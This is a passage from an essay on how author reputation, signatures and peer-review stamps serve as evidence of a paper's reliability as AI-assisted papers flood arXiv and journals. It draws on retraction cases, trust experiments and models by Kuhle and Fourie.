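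Other researchers soon noticed impossible numbers, including more deaths in Australia than the country had recorded. Mehra and two coauthors asked for an independent audit, and Surgisphere refused to give the auditors the full data. The three retracted the paper 13 days after publication, saying they could no longer vouch for the data. The New England Journal of Medicine retracted another Surgisphere paper the same day, and its authors acknowledged they hadn't all had access to the raw data. Mehra apologized for not doing enough to make sure the data source was suitable.

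In the second case, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper in November 2024 about an AI tool at a large company's materials laboratory. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials. Two of MIT's best-known economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it publicly. Acemoglu had just shared the Nobel prize, and Autor told the Wall Street Journal he was floored.

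In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew materials research raised doubts about the paper with Acemoglu and Autor. They alerted MIT, which investigated. In May MIT announced it had "no confidence in the veracity of the research" and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper.

A reader should have treated the two sets of names differently. Mehra was an author and had accepted responsibility for the data, so it was reasonable to assume that he or a coauthor outside the company had examined them. Acemoglu and Autor had accepted no such responsibility. Their praise was good evidence that the question mattered and that the results would be important if true. But outside admirers don't normally inspect a student's raw data, so readers had no good reason to treat the praise as a check on whether the experiment had happened.

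In both cases, answerability also worked. Mehra sought an audit, and Acemoglu and Autor reported the doubts about the paper instead of defending it. This limited the damage, but it didn't help anyone who had already believed the results.

After the retraction, The Lancet began to require that more than one author had directly accessed and verified the data. Readers learn more from this requirement than from a general promise of responsibility, because it specifies what the authors must have done.

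### Why trust can cancel a large stake

Fear for one's reputation can be a weak reason to check a coauthor's data, even when exposure is quick and the potential loss is enormous, as in the Surgisphere case. A check is worth making only if there is a real chance of finding something, and hardly anyone suspects a coauthor of supplying unreliable or invented data. Suppose an author puts the chance of bad data at one in a thousand and faces an expected penalty 100 times the benefit of publishing. A check certain to reveal the problem would still be worth only a tenth of that benefit. Asking a colleague for the raw data can also feel like an accusation, which further discourages checking.

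People could come to trust AI systems in the same way as the systems improve. In the earlier example, where 30% of the proofs were wrong, a check that caught 80% of errors was worth 0.46 to the mathematician at an expected penalty of 5. If only 1% were wrong, the check would be worth 0.03, and she would sign without checking. When the NASA students' aid gave an instruction, it was right 94% of the time, and the students followed most of the wrong instructions too. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do for most scientists.

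Having a reputation at risk seems to make a signer check when she thinks an error is quite likely, can easily look for it, and expects competent questions about how she checked. If checking is laborious and signing brings her little, she will probably refuse, as many of the BMJ's reviewers did. She is likely to sign without checking if publication is valuable and penalties are rare, or if she trusts the source so much that checking seems pointless.

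Two mathematicians can have the same ability and the same reputation at risk, yet their signatures can differ greatly in value. If checking takes 0.3 units of effort, the one who thinks 30% of a system's proofs are wrong will check before she signs, and the one who thinks 1% are wrong won't. A reader would learn more from the first mathematician's signature, even though the second is more confident.

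## How readers use names when checking is scarce

Readers see both mathematicians' names but can't tell which of the two checked the proof, and the one who didn't may well sound more certain. A reader who assumes that she did check it will mistake her signature for evidence. How much an endorsement informs or misleads readers therefore depends partly on how they interpret it.

### Confident people who turn out to be wrong

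Experiments support Marsili's point that confident statements persuade people more but put more of the speaker's reputation at risk. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, gave participants the same advice from two people, one confident and one not. Participants were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but once they learned the advice was bad, they trusted the hesitant one more.

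Some participants chose between advisers who differed in competence rather than confidence, and they followed the more competent one. When the advice proved bad, that adviser lost less trust than the confident adviser whom other participants had followed. The difference between competence and confidence here is close to the difference between a track record and a stake.

These participants always found out that the advice was wrong, which readers of a scientific paper often don't.

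Confidence sometimes deserves the weight people give it. In Pulford, Colman and colleagues' *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018), pairs of participants conferred before trying to identify a target for money, and only one member of each pair had strong information about it. The results of a face-identification task supported the idea that people are confident when they know they are right, and that their confidence persuades others. But both members of a pair wanted the right answer, while a scientist who wants a publication may have a reason to bluff.

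People also care about what evidence a confident speaker had. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, asked 108 people to rate the credibility of two witnesses to a car accident from 1 to 6. Both witnesses identified the same man as a passenger, but only one was confident. The confident witness scored 4.38 at first and 2.67 once participants learned that he had picked the wrong man. The witness's score recovered to 4.07 when participants then learned that the real passenger had an identical twin.

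Another 109 people read about witnesses who had picked the right man. The confident witness scored 4.79 after this news, but only 3.43 after camera footage showed that the passenger had faced away from the witnesses the whole time. The hesitant witness's score barely changed.

A mathematician who signs a proof she can't follow is more like the witness who never saw the passenger's face than the one who met a twin. If these results carry over to science, colleagues would think less of her for signing it even if the theorem is true. That would be a reason not to sign without checking even when errors rarely come to light, but only if colleagues could find out what she had checked. She could defend herself by showing that the AI system had an excellent record. Pozzi and Mazzarella cite evidence that people trust second-hand claims less than first-hand ones, but that they trust them more when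 the original source is credible.

People reportedly prefer a cautious speaker to a confident one when nobody could know the answer. Readers might therefore discount a confident endorsement of an uncheckable proof if they realise that it is uncheckable, but those from a neighbouring field often won't realise this.

### One paper under different names

Names influence even referees who have the whole paper in front of them. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. The main comparison covers 313 reports from referees whose invitations named no author. Each then received a manuscript that named only Smith, only Inoua, or nobody.

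| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |

Referees who saw Smith's name also rated the conclusions as better supported by the data and the figures as more appropriate. In a separate part of the experiment, the invitation to review named an author. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% agreed when it named Smith and 28.5% when it named Inoua, so a name can also affect whether researchers are willing to review a paper.

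The experiment can't show whether referees trusted Smith's track record or thought he had more to lose. He had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42, so he had both a much longer record and a much larger reputation to lose. Huber and colleagues think that referees knew Smith's earlier work and assumed this paper was equally good. If so, the effect came from his record. To isolate the effect of stake, an experimenter would have to keep the scientist the same and vary his commitment, for example by showing some readers a statement that Smith guaranteed the results and others a note thanking him for comments.

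It is also hard to say whether the referees gave Smith's name too much weight. If his papers are usually better than Inoua's, a reader who can't judge finance papers would be sensible to rely on his name. But if a referee relies on it too, that reader may take the paper's acceptance as a second reason for confidence, even though it partly reflects the same name.

A Nobel laureate is an extreme case. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, a study of how reviewers judge abstracts, found little sign that they favour authors from prestigious countries or institutions.

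### More papers for the same readers

These referees had agreed to spend time on the paper, but most papers aren't guaranteed that attention. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. If scientists spend as much time reading new papers as they did in 2024, each paper now gets about half as much attention. Boboris writes that before AI there was a fairly obvious limit to how many independent papers a person could produce. Readers could once take a new paper as a sign that somebody had spent time on it.

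Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month. It calls this a stopgap while it works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Rejected papers count towards the limit but papers that a coauthor submits do not, as theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed out on Mastodon. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different members submit.

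The limit may still discourage some weak papers, because submitting one uses up a slot, but it does not restrict how many papers a person can sign. If ten researchers each submit two papers a month, all ten can put their names on all 20.

Submissions rose again in the first month of the limit, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month of data is weak evidence of the limit's effect, since the number might have been higher without it.

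### Deciding whom to check

*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers who can't check everything and rely on the author's reputation instead. Kuhle defines reputation as the probability that a paper by the author is correct. This is closer to a track record than to a stake, because authors in the model lose nothing when they are wrong.

A reader can ignore a paper, trust it, or verify it and use it only if it is correct. Suppose using a correct result is worth 1 to the reader, using a wrong one is worth −2, and the effort of verifying subtracts 0.3. If the author is right with probability ρ, trusting is worth ρ − 2(1 − ρ) on average, verifying is worth ρ − 0.3, and ignoring the paper is worth 0.

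If the author is right 20% of the time, checking is worth −0.1 and trusting is much worse, so the reader ignores the paper. At 60%, checking is worth 0.3 and trusting −0.2, so the reader checks. At 95%, trusting is worth 0.85 and checking only 0.65, because a check would rarely find an error. The reader ignores authors who are right less than 30% of the time, checks those between 30% and 85%, and trusts the rest.

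The cost of 0.3 reflects the other papers the reader could have checked in the same time, so it rises when authors write more. In the model, authors write twice as many papers when the cost of writing halves, but readers have no more time than before.

The next table calculates this using the assumptions behind Kuhle's graphs. Reputations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and having a paper used is worth as much to its author as having written it. The first column gives the cost of writing as a share of the lowest cost at which readers could still check everything.

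| Cost of writing | Cost of verifying | Readers ignore authors below | Readers trust authors from | Share of papers verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 58% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 59% |
| 27% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 29% |
| 11% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 12% |
| Almost 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Almost 0 |

Readers at first check both an author who is right 40% of the time and one who is right 72% of the time. Once writing takes no effort, they check almost nothing. They trust authors who are right more than two thirds of the time and ignore the rest, so they ignore the first author and trust the second. At the two-thirds cutoff, trusting an author is worth exactly as much as ignoring them.

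The same rule could describe a journal that rejects papers by unknown authors without review, sends papers by moderately well-known authors to referees, and accepts papers by famous authors on their reputation. Kuhle sees the experiment with Smith's paper as a sign that this happens.

The table assumes that a check catches every error. If a check catches only 80% of errors and costs 0.3, readers check only authors whose reliability is between 0.50 and 0.81. If it catches 45% or less, they check nobody. Readers can therefore come to rely more on names when papers are hard to check, even if there are no more papers than before.

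AI can also make checking easier. Kuhle shows that readers check a wider range of authors if the attention a check requires falls proportionally faster than the effort of writing. In one of his examples, readers can again verify everything once writing takes half as much effort as before and checking takes a quarter.

An unknown author, such as a doctoral student, could get the same benefit for a single paper by making it easy to check. If a Lean proof reduced the effort of checking from 0.3 to 0.05, the reader would check the paper even if the author was right only 10% of the time.

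Readers who can't keep up may also ask an AI system to summarize a whole literature. Kuhle assumes that the summary reports whatever most papers conclude. If careful papers are right 80% of the time, the summary of a large literature is reliable until 37.5% of the papers repeat one AI system's answer. Above that share, the summary is wrong whenever the repeated answer is wrong. The summarizing system would then have to give those papers less weight, which requires knowing how each paper was produced. Kuhle expects authors' reputations to matter again for this reason.

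### Track records from before AI

The model's weak point is its assumption that each author's reliability stays fixed, no matter how easy writing becomes. Kuhle mentions in a footnote that reputations may come from work published before the flood of AI-written papers. But if trusted authors start signing AI-written work that they can't judge, their old papers no longer show how reliable the new ones are. This is an inference, since the model doesn't cover authors who change how they work.

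Suppose a mathematician has published 60 papers, of which 57 are correct. She then signs ten AI-written papers, of which only six are correct, and readers discover one of the four errors. Readers now know of four errors in her 70 papers, so her record looks 94% correct, and those who trust anyone above 85% still trust her. They expect each new paper to be worth about 0.83, but the AI-written ones are worth −0.2 on average. Readers would do better to ignore the AI-written papers, and better still to check them.

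Readers would correct her record if they kept finding her errors, but in the model they don't check the authors they trust. Trusted authors also write the most papers, twice as many as ignored authors under the table's assumptions, because readers use everything they write.

An old record can also make an author look less reliable than they now are. A careless author might have improved since starting to run drafts through an AI model, as many of Gehrunger's colleagues now do. Readers would do better to keep a separate record for each way an author works, but they can do that only if authors say how they produced each paper.

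### One stamp for two kinds of check

A journal's name can also hide how much a paper was checked. Fourie (2026), in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, models a journal whose expert referees have time for only a quarter of its submissions. The journal can reject the rest unread or give them to an AI screen that passes 75% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. Readers see that the journal approved a paper but not whether an expert read it.

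Suppose the journal receives 400 papers, of which 80 are good. The referees, who make no mistakes in the model, read 100 papers and approve the 20 good ones. The screen handles the other 300 and passes 45 good papers and 48 bad ones. A reader who knew which papers the referees had approved would be certain those were good and would give each paper the screen passed a 48% chance of being good. Without that information, the reader would give each of the 113 approved papers a 58% chance.

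Authors could make matters worse by running the same tool before they submit. If they can easily fix whatever it flags without improving the research, the screen passes all 300 papers it checks. The journal then approves 320 papers, of which 80 are good, so its approval raises a reader's confidence only from 20% to 25%. This is plausible because two leading economics publishers announced partnerships in August 2026 with Refine, an AI tool that runs technical checks on papers.

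Rejecting the unread papers would keep out bad work, but also many good papers. Fourie measures what approval is worth to an author by how much more confident readers are in approved papers than in the others. With these numbers, the strict journal's approval is worth more if fewer than 41% of submissions are good. Above 41%, the screening journal's approval is worth more, even though some of its approved papers are bad, because so many of the strict journal's rejected papers are good.

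The strict policy can also make readers rely more on who the authors are. Suppose 20% of papers from one group of universities are good and 30% from another. Among papers without the journal's approval, readers should rate the stronger group's 8.5 percentage points higher if the journal rejects unread papers, but only 3.4 points higher if it screens them. A rejection after screening is strong evidence against a paper whoever wrote it, while a strict journal may have rejected the paper without looking at it. This happens even if the referees never see the authors' names. (For two groups that both produce mostly good work, such as 80% and 90%, the effect is the other way round.)

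If a mathematician reads some proofs line by line and only runs an AI checker on others, readers may not be able to tell from her signature which proofs she read. Readers had the same problem with OpenAI's name on its 2026 papers.

Fourie's own paper gives readers more than a name. In a note, Fourie reports choosing the question, assumptions and argument, and using AI tools for tasks including derivations, drafting and looking for flaws. Fourie adds, "I reviewed every claim and remain responsible for all errors." A reader who believes this knows that Fourie reviewed the paper, but not how many errors that review would have caught.
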